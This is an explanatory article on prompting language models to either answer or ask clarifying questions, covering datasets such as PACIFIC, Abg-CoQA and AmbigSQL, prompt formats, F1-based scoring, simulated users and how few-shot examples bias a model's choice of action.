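# Prompting language models to answer or ask: standard, chain-of-thought and mixed-initiative examples

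## The choice between answering and asking

A language model that receives an unclear request can pick one meaning and answer, or it can ask the user what they meant. Developers can influence this choice through the prompt, the text the model reads before it replies. A common way is to include sample conversations in which an assistant sometimes answers and sometimes asks.

One such conversation comes from PACIFIC, a dataset of questions and answers about company financial reports. The user has been asking about a company's pension figures and now wants to know how much the pension would change after a 1% increase and after a 1% decrease, but doesn't say in what. If the user means the discount rate, the interest rate a company uses to express future pension payments in today's money, an increase lowers the figure by $39,145 and a decrease raises it by $49,361. If the user means future salary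 growth, an increase adds $7,572 and a decrease subtracts $6,919. The assistant asks, "Which rate of increase and decrease are you talking about?" The user says future salary growth and gets the second pair of numbers. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) includes this exchange in a sample prompt. The turns just before it were about the discount rate, so a model that guessed would probably have given the first pair, which is wrong in both size and direction.

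An action is what a reply does in the conversation. Chen and colleagues allow two, ANSWER and CLARIFY. A request is ambiguous when it has two or more plausible readings that call for different answers. If both rates moved the pension by the same amount, the assistant would have no reason to ask. A clarifying question asks the user which reading they intended. In mixed-initiative dialogue, the assistant can redirect the conversation this way instead of leaving the user in full control. An in-context example is a sample conversation, like the pension one, placed in the prompt for the model to imitate. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets.

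### Deciding to ask, and wording the question

*PACIFIC* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the finance dataset, treats deciding whether to ask and writing the reply as separate sub-tasks. The system first predicts whether the user's question needs clarifying, then writes either a clarifying question or an answer. Dialogue systems traditionally had a separate component for each step. Language models usually have no separate planning stage, as *Learning to clarify* (Chen and Sun, 2025) points out, so the decision is visible only in the reply.

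A model can correctly decide to ask a question but ask about the wrong thing. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous programming requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions than most models but often missed the ambiguities that mattered.

Answering and asking can each lose points, and *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) quantifies both losses. The paper opens with the example of a person who walks into a room full of jackets and asks what size "that jacket" is. In the researchers' test, which they built from shopping dialogues, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and each question loses 0.1. With two jackets still possible, a blind guess earns 0 on average, while a question that separates them, followed by the right answer, earns 0.9. With only one jacket possible, asking first reduces the score from 1 to 0.9. Answering an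 unclear request (under-asking) therefore lowers the score far more than questioning a clear one (over-asking). The researchers chose these values, and an impatient user might set the penalty for a question much higher.

### Why chat models tend to guess

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared how often models recognise ambiguous questions with how often they ask about the ambiguity. They gave 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten models, the newest from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation. When asked outright whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the task was to answer the same questions, the models typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, but on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages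 to the prompt made the models ask even less often.

Two details qualify this result. Many of the models also tended to call clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition of ambiguity is bias. And in the answering task, the models were told to answer directly, which gave them little reason to ask.

Somewhat newer models ask questions when they have the means, but how often they ask varies by model. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a test in which three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing details and had a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On *ClarifyCodeBench*, nearly all models asked fewer questions than the task required. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions with its thinking mode on than off, so extra reasoning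 did not help.

One likely cause is how developers train chat models on human preferences. Raters usually see a conversation so far and rank several candidates for the next reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this favours a complete but presumptuous answer over a question, because the benefit of a question only appears a turn later, which the rater doesn't see. They found that scoring each reply by how the conversation turned out, with a simulated user answering the questions, produced models whose final answers were 4 to 5% better than those of models trained on ordinary rankings. This result fits their explanation, but it is weaker evidence than a direct test of the cause would be.

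A more direct test gives mixed support. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had models write the expert's next message in real conversations and counted the moves people use to check that they understand each other. In lessons between English teachers and their students, the teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of messages and GPT-3.5 in 0.6%. The researchers conclude that supervised fine-tuning (training on sample replies) does not increase such moves and that preference training reduces them. The results for clarifying questions alone are less clear. In emotional-support conversations, a version of the open model Mistral with preference training asked for clarification in 0.9% of messages, against 0.5% for a version with supervised fine-tuning only. The placement of its questions matched people's slightly less closely, but the margins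 of error were too wide to draw firm conclusions from either difference.

### Three formulas for a reply

If training leaves a model inclined to answer, a prompt can at least put the alternative in front of it. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues*, set out three ways of prompting as three probabilities. In each, the model writes what stands to the left of the bar, given what stands to the right. D is the task background, such as a story or a financial table, C is the conversation so far, and r is the reply. The simplest version is

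p(r | D, C)

Here the model reads the background and the conversation and replies. The second version adds A, a set of allowed actions, and has the model pick an action a from that set before it writes the reply:

p(a, r | D, C, A)

The third version has the model first write a thought t, which for unclear requests is a short analysis of whether the user's question is ambiguous:

p(t, a, r | D, C, A)

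Language models write from left to right, and each word depends on all the words before it. The third probability therefore splits into a product:

p(t | D, C, A) × p(a | D, C, A, t) × p(r | D, C, A, t, a)

The thought depends only on the prompt, the action depends on the prompt and the thought, and the reply depends on all three. A wrong judgement in the thought therefore tends to carry into the reply. If the thought concludes that the pension question is clear, the model will probably answer, and its answer will be a guess even if it does the arithmetic carefully. The model can still write that a request is ambiguous and then answer it anyway. In-context examples also go to the right of the bar, so they shift all of these probabilities at once.

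The same paper compares the three versions on one example, using ChatGPT as of March 2023. In a children's story, Santa Claus gives his reindeer candy to keep up their energy, and a good meal so that he won't have to share his cookies. The user asks why he makes sure they are well fed, and the question could refer to the candy or the meal.

With the plain prompt, ChatGPT guessed that they need energy for the journey. When given a choice of actions, it chose to ask a question, but it asked who "he" referred to, which was already clear. When also prompted to write a thought first, it listed several things Santa does for the reindeer, concluded that the question was ambiguous, and asked, "Which reason are you referring to?" This question is relevant but vague, because the user would have to know the possible reasons to answer it. The reference question in the dataset names both options. In this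 one case, giving ChatGPT a choice of actions was enough to make it ask instead of guess, and adding the thought led to a better question.

### Three test sets

Chen and colleagues tested prompts on three datasets, and the ambiguity in each has a different origin.

PACIFIC is built from TAT-QA, a set of financial questions with expert answers about documents that mix tables and text. Two annotators with postgraduate training in finance or a similar field turned these questions into conversations. One played the user, putting related questions in order and shortening them the way people do in speech. When a question named several things, this annotator could delete one to make the question ambiguous. The other annotator, playing the assistant, then asked for the missing item, and the user supplied it in the next turn. The dataset has 2,757 conversations and 19,008 turns, and the assistant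 asks a clarifying question in 13.0% of those turns. Because the annotators knew what they had deleted, each clarifying question has a definite target. This makes the data easy to check, but the ambiguity is probably tidier than in real users' questions.

*Abg-CoQA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) covers children's stories, literature, school exam texts, news and Wikipedia. The researchers took existing conversations about these passages and cut the history to one or two turns. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly with the full history but incorrectly with the shortened one. Crowd workers decided which of these were ambiguous, and for each ambiguous question wrote a clarifying question, the possible replies and the answer that follows from each reply. Of 8,615 questions, 994 (11.5%) are ambiguous.

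In about half of a sample of 50 ambiguous cases, a word could refer to more than one thing. For example, after a discussion of a film role played by Meryl Streep, "What did she do?" could be about the actress or her character. The other cases were unclear about a time, an event or the type of answer the user wanted.

These labels are not very reliable. When two workers judged the same 68 Abg-CoQA questions, their agreement on which were ambiguous was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two people who checked PACIFIC reached 0.62. When a model's choice to answer or ask is marked wrong on Abg-CoQA, it may still match a second worker's judgment. Chen and colleagues list the assumption that such labels are objective as part of their work's biggest limitation.

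They built the third dataset, AmbigSQL, themselves. They started from Spider, a collection of plain-English requests, each paired with the correct query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. A language model, Gemini Ultra 1.0, rewrote each clear request to be vague and wrote a clarifying question to go with it. The new versions were vague about the information the user wanted, the group it concerned or how to present the results. For example, "How many singers do we have?" became "Tell me about the singers." The test portion contains 1,034 clear requests and a vague version of each, so half the requests need a clarifying question, compared with about one in eight in the other two datasets.

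### What the missing information is worth

AmbigSQL also gives a rough measure of how much asking could help. Chen and colleagues first had two models write queries from the vague requests alone. They then gave the same models each vague request together with a clarifying question and the user's clear restatement. A query counted as correct if it returned the same results as the reference query.

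| Model | Correct with the vague request only | Correct with clarification turns supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 28.5% | 68.7% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.0 | 31.2% | 77.0% |

The gain of 40.2 percentage points for Pro and 45.8 for Ultra is best read as an upper limit. The models did not have to notice the ambiguity or think of a question, and the last turn gave them the original clear request in full, which is more than many users would offer. The first column shows that forced guesses were still right more than a quarter of the time. The second shows that Ultra failed on 23% of requests even with nothing left to clarify, so some of its errors were in writing the query. These results are from 2024, on the first generation of Gemini models, and a newer model could do better in both columns.

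A prompt can capture some of that gain only if the model itself decides whether to answer or ask. Chen and colleagues compared three formats for the example conversations, which draw on the formulas above but don't match them exactly. The standard format shows the conversations under one general instruction to answer or ask, with no notes between the turns. In the chain-of-thought format, the model writes a judgement of whether the request is ambiguous before it gives each reply. The mixed-initiative format, which they call Proactive MIPrompt, puts a sentence before each assistant turn stating whether the assistant answers or asks, and lists the allowed actions at the last turn.

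## How to score a prompt that may answer or ask

To compare these formats, a tester has to record what the model chose to do as well as whether its final answer was right. Chen and colleagues use conversations in which every user turn has a label for the correct action. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Cut a conversation off after one of the user's turns. The background document, the earlier turns and the user's latest message form the test input. Set aside the dataset's own reply, its action label and the final answer to the user's request.
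2. Put the test input after the prompt and sample a reply from the model.
3. Classify the reply as ANSWER or CLARIFY and compare it with the label.
4. If the model asked a question, have a user simulator (a second language model that plays the user) respond. Let the tested model reply again, and repeat until it answers.
5. Compare the final answer with the one in the dataset.

A trajectory consists of the turns from the user's request to the final answer. Each trajectory starts from the dataset's history, so a mistake on one request doesn't carry over to the next, though it might in a real conversation. The published procedure doesn't limit the number of questions, so a practical test needs a cap, because a model that kept asking would never finish step 4.

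### Scoring the choice of action

Accuracy is the percentage of turns on which the model took the labelled action. When most requests are clear, a model can score well on it without ever asking a question. F1 scores make this easier to see. Each action has its own F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For ANSWER, precision is the share of the model's answers that came on turns labelled ANSWER. Recall is the share of turns labelled ANSWER on which the model did answer. The formula is

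F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that 85 of 100 requests are clear, 15 are ambiguous, and a model answers all of them. Its accuracy is 85.0%. For ANSWER, its precision is 0.85 and its recall is 1, so F1 is 0.919. For CLARIFY, F1 is 0, because the model never asks. Weighted F1 averages the two scores in proportion to how often each label occurs, so it is 0.85 × 0.919 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.781, or 78.1 on a scale of 100. Macro F1 is the plain average of 0.919 and 0, which is 0.459, or 45.9 on the same scale.

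The table compares this model with two others on the same 100 requests.

| Behaviour | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 85.0 | 78.1 | 45.9 |
| Asks about all 15 ambiguous requests and 15 clear ones | 85.0 | 86.8 | 78.5 |
| Asks about 7 ambiguous requests and no clear ones | 92.0 | 90.7 | 79.6 |

Accuracy gives the same score to a model that never asks and a model that asks twice as often as it should. Weighted F1 gives them different scores, but it still gives 78.1 to a model that fails on every ambiguous request. Macro F1 shows that failure most clearly, but it doesn't show whether a model asks too often or too rarely. Users would notice the difference between a model that asks 15 needless questions and one that fails to ask 8 necessary ones, but the two get almost the same macro F1.

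### Gemini Ultra on PACIFIC

The example is close to a real case. Chen and colleagues tested on PACIFIC's validation set, where clarifying questions are somewhat more common than in the full dataset. Deng and colleagues count 320 clarifying turns among the set's 1,982, or 16.1%. From these counts, one can calculate what a model that never asks would score and compare it with Gemini Ultra 1.0, which Chen and colleagues prompted in the standard format with ten sample conversations.

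| Model | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks (calculated) | 83.9 | 76.5 | 45.6 |
| Gemini Ultra 1.0, standard format | 84.5 | 77.9 | 49.4 |

Gemini Ultra's scores suggest that it almost never asked. If the test covered every turn in the validation set, all three scores are consistent with it asking 12 questions, each on a turn labelled CLARIFY, and answering the other 1,970. It would then have missed 308 of the 320 ambiguous requests, even though its prompt included an instruction to ask if there was any ambiguity. The paper gives no post-clarification score for this model, probably because so few trajectories contained a question.

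Accuracy can mislead. After a common kind of preference training on 50 conversations, the much smaller Zephyr 7B scored slightly below Gemini Ultra on accuracy in the same test (84.3) but ten points above it on macro F1 (59.4).

About a fifth of the clear turns in PACIFIC are also very easy. After each clarifying question, the user supplies the missing detail, and the label for that turn is ANSWER. A model can get these turns right by answering whenever the assistant has just asked a question. On AmbigSQL, where half the requests are vague, a model that never asks would score only 50% on accuracy.

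Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, avoid much of this confusion by reporting accuracy separately for clear and ambiguous turns. They tested two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on PACIFIC. Before training on the dataset, both models chose the right action on most clear turns but on almost no ambiguous ones.

### Scoring what the reply contains

A correct action can still lead to a useless question or a wrong answer, so Chen and colleagues also score content. The turn score compares the model's immediate reply, which may be an answer or a question, with the dataset's reply at the same point. The trajectory score compares the final answer, after any questions, with the dataset's final answer. The post-clarification score is the trajectory score computed only on trajectories in which the model asked a question first.

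The test for a match depends on the dataset. On PACIFIC, the score is the overlap in words and numbers between the two texts. On Abg-CoQA, the reading dataset, a small language model turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the score is the similarity between the lists. On AmbigSQL, the test is again whether the final query returns the right results.

The turn score can be badly wrong for questions on PACIFIC. In the pension conversation, the reference question is "Which rate of increase and decrease are you talking about?" The question "Do you mean the discount rate or future salary growth?" would be more helpful, but it shares only the words "you" and "rate" with the reference. The question "Which year of increase and decrease are you talking about?" would match nine of the ten words but be about the wrong thing.

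The trajectory score does not depend on how the reference question is worded, but it gives full credit for a lucky guess. On Abg-CoQA, Chen and colleagues limit this by running each ambiguous request once for every meaning the user could have had, so a single guess cannot match them all. The trajectory score also has no penalty for asking, so a model that questions every request loses nothing as long as its final answers are right. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's scoring rule would penalise that model.

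The post-clarification score covers only the requests each model chose to ask about, so different models may be scored on different requests. A model that asks about 20 easy requests could score higher than one that asks about 300 mixed ones and still be less useful. The score also includes clear requests that needed no question, and these may be easier to answer afterwards. Su and Healey use a cleaner version that counts final answers only where the model took the correct action. After training, their Llama model asked on 68% of ambiguous turns, and its final answer was right in 28% of those cases. Multiplying the two gives 19%, the share of all ambiguous turns where the model asked and then answered correctly. Reporting all three numbers shows whether a model fails to ask or asks and then answers wrongly.

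Automatic matching can also reject correct answers. In one PACIFIC conversation shown by Chen and colleagues, the user asks for a company's net profit or loss after tax. The text gives a loss of $9.8 million, and the table gives 9,819, presumably in thousands. A trained model asked which year the user meant, was told "FY19" and answered with the table's figure. The paper counts this as wrong because the reference answer comes from the text. Su and Healey instead have GPT-4o judge whether the final answer means the same as the reference, which allows for differences in format but adds another model that can make mistakes.

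### The action classifier

Chen and colleagues use Gemini Ultra 1.0 to classify each reply as an answer or a question. The prompt contains ten examples, each with the background document, the conversation and a closing sentence that labels the assistant's last message as a clarifying question or a direct answer. Gemini then completes the same sentence for a new reply. They consider this task much simpler than judging whether a request is ambiguous, which should be true for most replies.

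Some replies are hard to classify as either an answer or a question. A model might give the pension figures for the discount rate and then ask if the user meant salary growth. Or it might give both pairs of numbers, each under its own assumption, which could save the user a turn. With only two labels, the classifier has to label this second reply an answer, and the test then marks the action as wrong. The opposite error can occur when a model ends its answers with "Would you like more detail?", because the classifier might label the offer a clarifying question.

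Even a small classifier error rate matters when a model rarely asks questions. If the classifier had mistaken 1% of Gemini Ultra's 1,970 answers on PACIFIC for questions, it would have added about 20 false questions to the 12 real ones. The reported scores rule out that many, so the classifier probably handled Ultra's replies well. Newer chat models tend to write longer replies with more offers and caveats, so a tester should check a few hundred of these by hand before trusting the classifier. The classifier's prompt also needs checking, because one published example for AmbigSQL contains a stray line from the prompt Chen and colleagues used to generate the dataset.

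### The simulated user

The same Gemini model simulates the user. On PACIFIC and Abg-CoQA, it first reads the conversation and lists what the user wants to know. It then receives this list, the background and the conversation so far, including the tested model's question, and writes the user's next message. Each stage has three hand-written examples. If the list is wrong, the simulated user will pursue the wrong goal. If the list is right but has five items, the simulated user may still respond about the wrong item.

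On AmbigSQL, the simulator sees the correct database query instead of a list. In one of its examples, the user asks, "what is the county?" and wants the county of a particular university campus. The assistant asks whether the user wants all the counties in the database. The simulated user replies by explaining which campus they mean, even though the assistant didn't ask about that. A simulator that follows this example will give the missing information in response to a poor question, and the post-clarification score will then make the question look useful.

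Su and Healey designed a stricter simulator. GPT-4o receives the dataset's clarifying question and the user's response to it. If the tested model asks for the same information, GPT-4o returns that response. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant". This penalises poor questions, but it can also penalise sensible ones about ambiguities that the dataset's creators missed. Real users probably fall between the two simulators, and running a test with both would show how much a result depends on how readily the simulated user answers.

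A score based only on the final answer can also miss that the model ignored the user's clarification. In an Abg-CoQA example from Chen and colleagues, the user wants to know what a character, Meghan, asked, and the model asks whether they mean that morning or the night before. The simulated user chooses the night before. The model then says what Meghan asked "that morning", and the paper marks the answer as correct because it matches the reference.

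*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons for caution about simulated users. It compared them with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer-service tasks for a shop. The assistants' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulated users made the assistants look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were also poorer stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English than for other groups.

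For comparison, the best and worst of the three prompt formats differ by 8.6 points in trajectory score on PACIFIC with Gemini Pro 1.5. Using the same simulator for every prompt removes part of the problem, but that simulator may still respond better to one prompt's style of question than to another's.

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) reports a similar split in online shopping. Simulated customers matched people in how often they completed the task and how many turns they took, but chose different products and interacted differently. This suggests that simulations are more reliable for counting turns than for showing how users respond. *MirrorBench* (2026) lists wordiness, slipping out of the user's role and inconsistent goals as typical failures of simulated users. Any of these could affect a response to a clarifying question, but this evidence doesn't measure how much. *Human vs. Agent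 in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that direct comparisons between simulated and real users were still scarce.

Most simulators also play a cooperative user. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds users who are vague, go off topic, contradict themselves, get facts wrong or refuse to clarify. A prompt for public use needs at least some tests with such users.

### Whether the request really needed a question

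All the action scores assume that the dataset's labels are correct, which the low agreement between Abg-CoQA's workers puts in doubt. The content scores also assume that the dataset's clarifying questions are appropriate and its final answers are true. Chen and colleagues list all three assumptions. PACIFIC's agreement figure is higher, at 0.62, but it comes from two people who checked finished conversations for mistakes of any kind, so it doesn't directly measure whether they would agree on when to ask.

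More recent evidence is also indirect. For ClarifyMT-Bench, two annotators decided whether to keep or remove ambiguous requests that came with clarifying questions. They agreed on 86% of a sample, but most pairs of decisions would have matched by chance, so the agreement after correcting for chance was 0.60. They judged whether each item was well formed and in the right category, which is a narrower task than deciding whether an assistant should interrupt a user.

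In language tasks generally, people can disagree about a label because the instructions are loose, the text is unclear or they bring different experiences to it (*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, 2026). Better instructions can reduce the first kind of disagreement. For clarification, they should at least say what the annotator may read before deciding. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) gives the example of "How about 2018?" in PACIFIC. The question is incomplete on its own, but its meaning is clear because the previous turn was about long-term debt. A question that names the debt but no year can be ambiguous if the table covers two years. An annotator who doesn't see the same history and table as the model will get such cases wrong.

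Annotators can also choose the same label while interpreting the text differently, as *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) describes for a task where they judge whether one sentence follows from another. In a clarification dataset, two annotators could both mark the pension question as ambiguous, one because of the rate and the other because of the year. Asking annotators to write down the readings they see would reveal this. A tester can also collect several labels per turn and report scores on the disputed turns separately.

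Even when a prompt is correctly labeled ambiguous, asking for clarification may not be worthwhile. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out that "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but rarely does. Some users also care more about speed, and others about avoiding mistakes. Zhang and Choi therefore count a question as worthwhile if the model would have answered wrongly without the clarification and correctly with it.

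In one test, a system rates each request by how much clarification is likely to help. The tester then allows questions on a fixed share of requests, say 10%, supplies a ready-made clarifying question and response for those with the highest ratings, and scores all the final answers. Every system gets the same share of questions, so none can score higher just by asking more. A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a request where clarification would improve the answer gets a higher rating than one where it wouldn't. Random ratings would score 0.5.

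With this approach, the tester has to repeat the measurement for every new model, because whether a question helps depends on what the model already gets right. A prompt that produces only an answer or a question also gives no number to rank by, so the tester would have to ask the model for one or estimate it from repeated samples.

### What to log

A small test set can make two prompts look different by chance. With 320 ambiguous turns, as in PACIFIC's validation set, an under-asking rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way. With 30 ambiguous turns, the margin is about 18 points. For each prompt, a tester should log:

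- Over-asking rate: the share of clear requests on which the model asked a question. The counts inferred for Gemini Ultra on PACIFIC give 0%.
- Under-asking rate: the share of ambiguous requests that the model answered straight away. For Gemini Ultra, this comes to 96%.
- Question quality: whether the question would get the missing information from the user. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate questions from 0 to 5, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.658 with people's, so a person should still review a sample.
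- Final correctness: the share of correct final answers, with separate figures for clear requests, ambiguous requests the model asked about and ambiguous requests it answered at once.
- Number of turns: how many replies the model needed to reach its final answer, and how many conversations hit the cap without one.

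## The standard format and the choice of examples

In the standard format, Chen and colleagues build each PACIFIC example from three parts: an instruction to try to answer or to "ask a clarifying question if there is any ambiguity," the company's table with a passage of text, and the conversation. Each message in the conversation has only the speaker's name before it. After ten examples, the prompt gives the new document and conversation, and the model writes the assistant's next message.

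A made-up example about a swimming pool shows the layout. The instruction is to answer the visitor's question, or to ask for clarification if anything is ambiguous. The background is that the pool opens at 7 a.m. every day and closes at 9 p.m. on weekdays and 6 p.m. at weekends. Adults pay €6 on weekdays and €8 at weekends, and children pay half. The conversation has four requests:

| Request | Reply in the example | Reason for the reply |
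|---|---|---|
| When does the pool open? | 7 a.m. | The time is the same every day |
| How much is an adult ticket? | For a weekday or the weekend? | The two prices differ |
| The weekend. | €8 | The visitor has chosen |
| And for a child? | €4 | The conversation is already about the weekend |

The model sees only the first two columns, written out as a conversation.

Chen and colleagues word the instruction differently for each dataset. On AmbigSQL, they tell the assistant to write a query if it is "confident in the User's intent" and ask otherwise. This lets it guess when one reading is much more likely, whereas the wording "any ambiguity", taken literally, would justify a question about almost every request. On Abg-CoQA, they tell the assistant that some questions will be ambiguous but not what to do about them. Differences in results between the datasets may therefore come partly from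 the instruction.

### What the model has to work out

The model has to infer which feature of the second request led to a question. The intended rule is to ask when the request is ambiguous, given the background and the earlier turns. The other requests exclude some simpler rules. The visitor doesn't name a day when asking about the opening time and still gets an answer, so a missing day isn't enough to prompt a question. The request about a child's ticket also gets an answer, so the rule can't be to question every request about prices. But "ask about the first price" still fits the whole conversation. To find out what the model has learned, a tester could have a new visitor ask when the pool closes. A model that follows the intended rule will ask which day the visitor means, while one that connects questions with prices will probably just give a time.

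The PACIFIC example that Chen and colleagues print contains a similar contrast. The assistant gives six answers and asks three questions. Two of the questions follow requests about a 1% increase and a 1% decrease. One of these requests leaves out what would change, and the other is the pension question with the missing rate. Between these two requests, the user asks how "that amount" differs after the same two changes in the discount rate, and the assistant answers because the conversation has already established the amount. A model that simply linked the 1% wording to clarifying questions would wrongly ask for clarification here.

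Examples seem to teach more when they fit fewer possible rules. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) compared examples that fit several rules with examples that pointed more clearly to one. The second kind gave higher accuracy on both tasks tested, and the gap generally grew with more examples. This suggests teaching a model when to ask for clarification by using pairs of nearly identical requests, one clear and one ambiguous. Adding more examples that all fit the same wrong rule would probably help much less.

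The model may also copy unintended features of the examples. In the printed PACIFIC example, questions and quoted figures appear in square brackets, but calculations do not. Copying this pattern is harmless in a test on the same dataset, but the brackets would look odd to a customer.

### How many examples to use

For each experimental condition, Chen and colleagues drew ten conversations at random from a pool of 250, so the number of clarifying questions depended on chance. In PACIFIC, ten average conversations contain about 69 assistant replies, of which about nine are questions. In Abg-CoQA, each example leads up to one request that may need clarifying, and only 11.5% of these requests are ambiguous. If the pool had the same mix as the full dataset, about 29% of draws of ten would contain no clarifying question (0.885^10 ≈ 0.29). Because the draws were separate, the three formats may also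 have used different examples, which could explain some of the difference between their scores.

On other tasks, the best number of examples varied between studies and models. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) compared five models with zero to eight examples. GPT-4o-mini had its highest macro F1 with eight, Gemini Flash Lite with two and Llama 3.3 70B with none. Adding two examples reduced Llama's score from 0.907 to 0.635. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), most models improved at recognising illicit promotions until they had about 16 to 32 examples. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) found that three examples worked best for writing database queries.

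*Demystifying Feature Requests* (2025) tested a model on the task closest to clarification, detecting ambiguity in requests for new software features. When the model gave no reasoning, it did best without examples on four of the five types of ambiguity. When it gave reasoning, it did best with two examples on two of the types. Detecting ambiguity is only part of choosing between answering and asking, but the result is a good reason for any test to include a prompt with no examples.

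Longer prompts may also lead models to ask fewer questions. Su and Cardie's models asked even fewer when the prompt included relevant passages, and every PACIFIC example adds a table and a passage. It is unknown whether background material in the examples has the same effect.

### Choosing the examples

Deng and colleagues normally used one example, the first conversation in each dataset's training set, because the open model Vicuna 13B could process only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). To check how much the choice of example matters, they ran Vicuna with three different ones. They also compared three versions of the written reasoning that accompanies an example in their chain-of-thought prompt, each by a different person. Changing the example affected the results much more than changing who wrote the reasoning, but their conclusions about the prompt formats held with all three examples.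 This is a small check on one model from 2023, but it suggests choosing the example carefully before polishing the reasoning that goes with it.

Accuracy can vary a lot with which examples are randomly drawn for the prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about videos, with a second model judging its answers. With one example in the prompt, measured accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across five draws. The best draw beat the prompt without examples by 16 points, but the average gain was only 6 points, which could have been chance. If prompt formats are compared using one draw each, one format could easily score higher just because its examples were lucky.

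Constructing the examples carefully may reduce the problem. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tests four more sets of examples for a fact-checking task, all written in the same way as its original set. GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with these sets, and Llama 3.1 8B between 73.4 and 75.1. The task was different, so careful construction may not be the only reason for the smaller spread.

Examples can also change which meaning a model guesses. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a Russian question meant to ask how long crows incubate their eggs. With no examples, the model gave the number of eggs. After one example, about the year of Pushkin's birth, it gave the breeding season. After two, it gave the incubation time, which was the intended answer, but it was still guessing. In a test of clarification, examples that suggest the intended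 meaning could raise the score for final answers without making the model better at noticing ambiguity.

The examples should also match the kind of detail that users leave out. In the database task, *Bridging the Gap* found that examples with a similar query structure helped more than examples with similar wording. By analogy, an assistant for a clothes shop probably needs examples with a missing size or colour more than examples that merely mention the same products. Chen and colleagues always took examples from the dataset they were testing on, so their results don't show how well a finance example would work in a shop.

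### When most example replies are answers

Language models tend to repeat answers that are common in the prompt. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues called this majority-label bias in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). They gave GPT-3 short texts labelled positive or negative and asked it to label new ones. When most of the examples had one label, the model chose that label far too often, even though the test texts were evenly split. The bias also affected a fact-recall task, in which 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, compared with 24.7% of the correct answers.

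If a model favors the most common action in its examples, as it might favor the most common label, a prompt full of answers will make it ask too few questions. Gemini Ultra asked very few on PACIFIC, which fits this prediction, but its training could also explain that. Two other results don't fit. Gemini Pro 1.5, also with the standard format, asked clarifying questions about many clear requests on Abg-CoQA, where answers are just as dominant. In the Abg-CoQA prompt that Deng and colleagues print, the only example reply is a clarifying question, yet neither of their models produced a helpful question under standard prompting. Their instruction was only to generate a response, which may have mattered more than the example.

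The effect may be weaker for actions because each clarifying question is worded differently, while the word "positive" is the same every time. The model would have to copy a type of reply instead of a word.

More recent studies find majority-label bias in other tasks but disagree on whether it grows steadily or abruptly. In *BiasICL* (2025), models that read medical images gave positive diagnoses more often as the share of positive examples rose, and the relationship was mostly close to linear. Ahmad and colleagues instead found a sudden jump when they used Llama 3.1 8B to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. They gave the model four examples and changed only those examples, not the answers it judged.

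| Accepting verdicts among the examples | Answers accepted, first dataset | Answers accepted, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 50% (two sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 75% | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus, for comparison | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards accepting, so extra acceptances increase that bias, while extra rejections must first offset it. They used only one set of examples at 25% and one at 75%, and the 75% set also had a different mix of question types, so the exact shape of the effect is uncertain.

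Many chat models lean towards answering. If Ahmad and colleagues' explanation also holds for clarification, adding examples that answer could make these models even less likely to ask when they should, while adding one or two examples that ask might change little. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balanced examples, and an even split between answering and asking is a reasonable starting point. In a service where few real requests are ambiguous, an even split could make the model ask too often, so the tester should also check how it handles clear requests.

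### The order of the examples

Zhao and colleagues also found recency bias, a tendency to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and then one negative, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the test texts negative. In another test, its accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order of the same four examples.

A complete PACIFIC conversation ends with an answer, because an answer follows every clarification. The example Chen and colleagues print for the standard format ends with two answers, while their examples for the other two formats end with a clarifying question. If the actual prompts ended the same way, recency bias could account for part of the difference between the formats.

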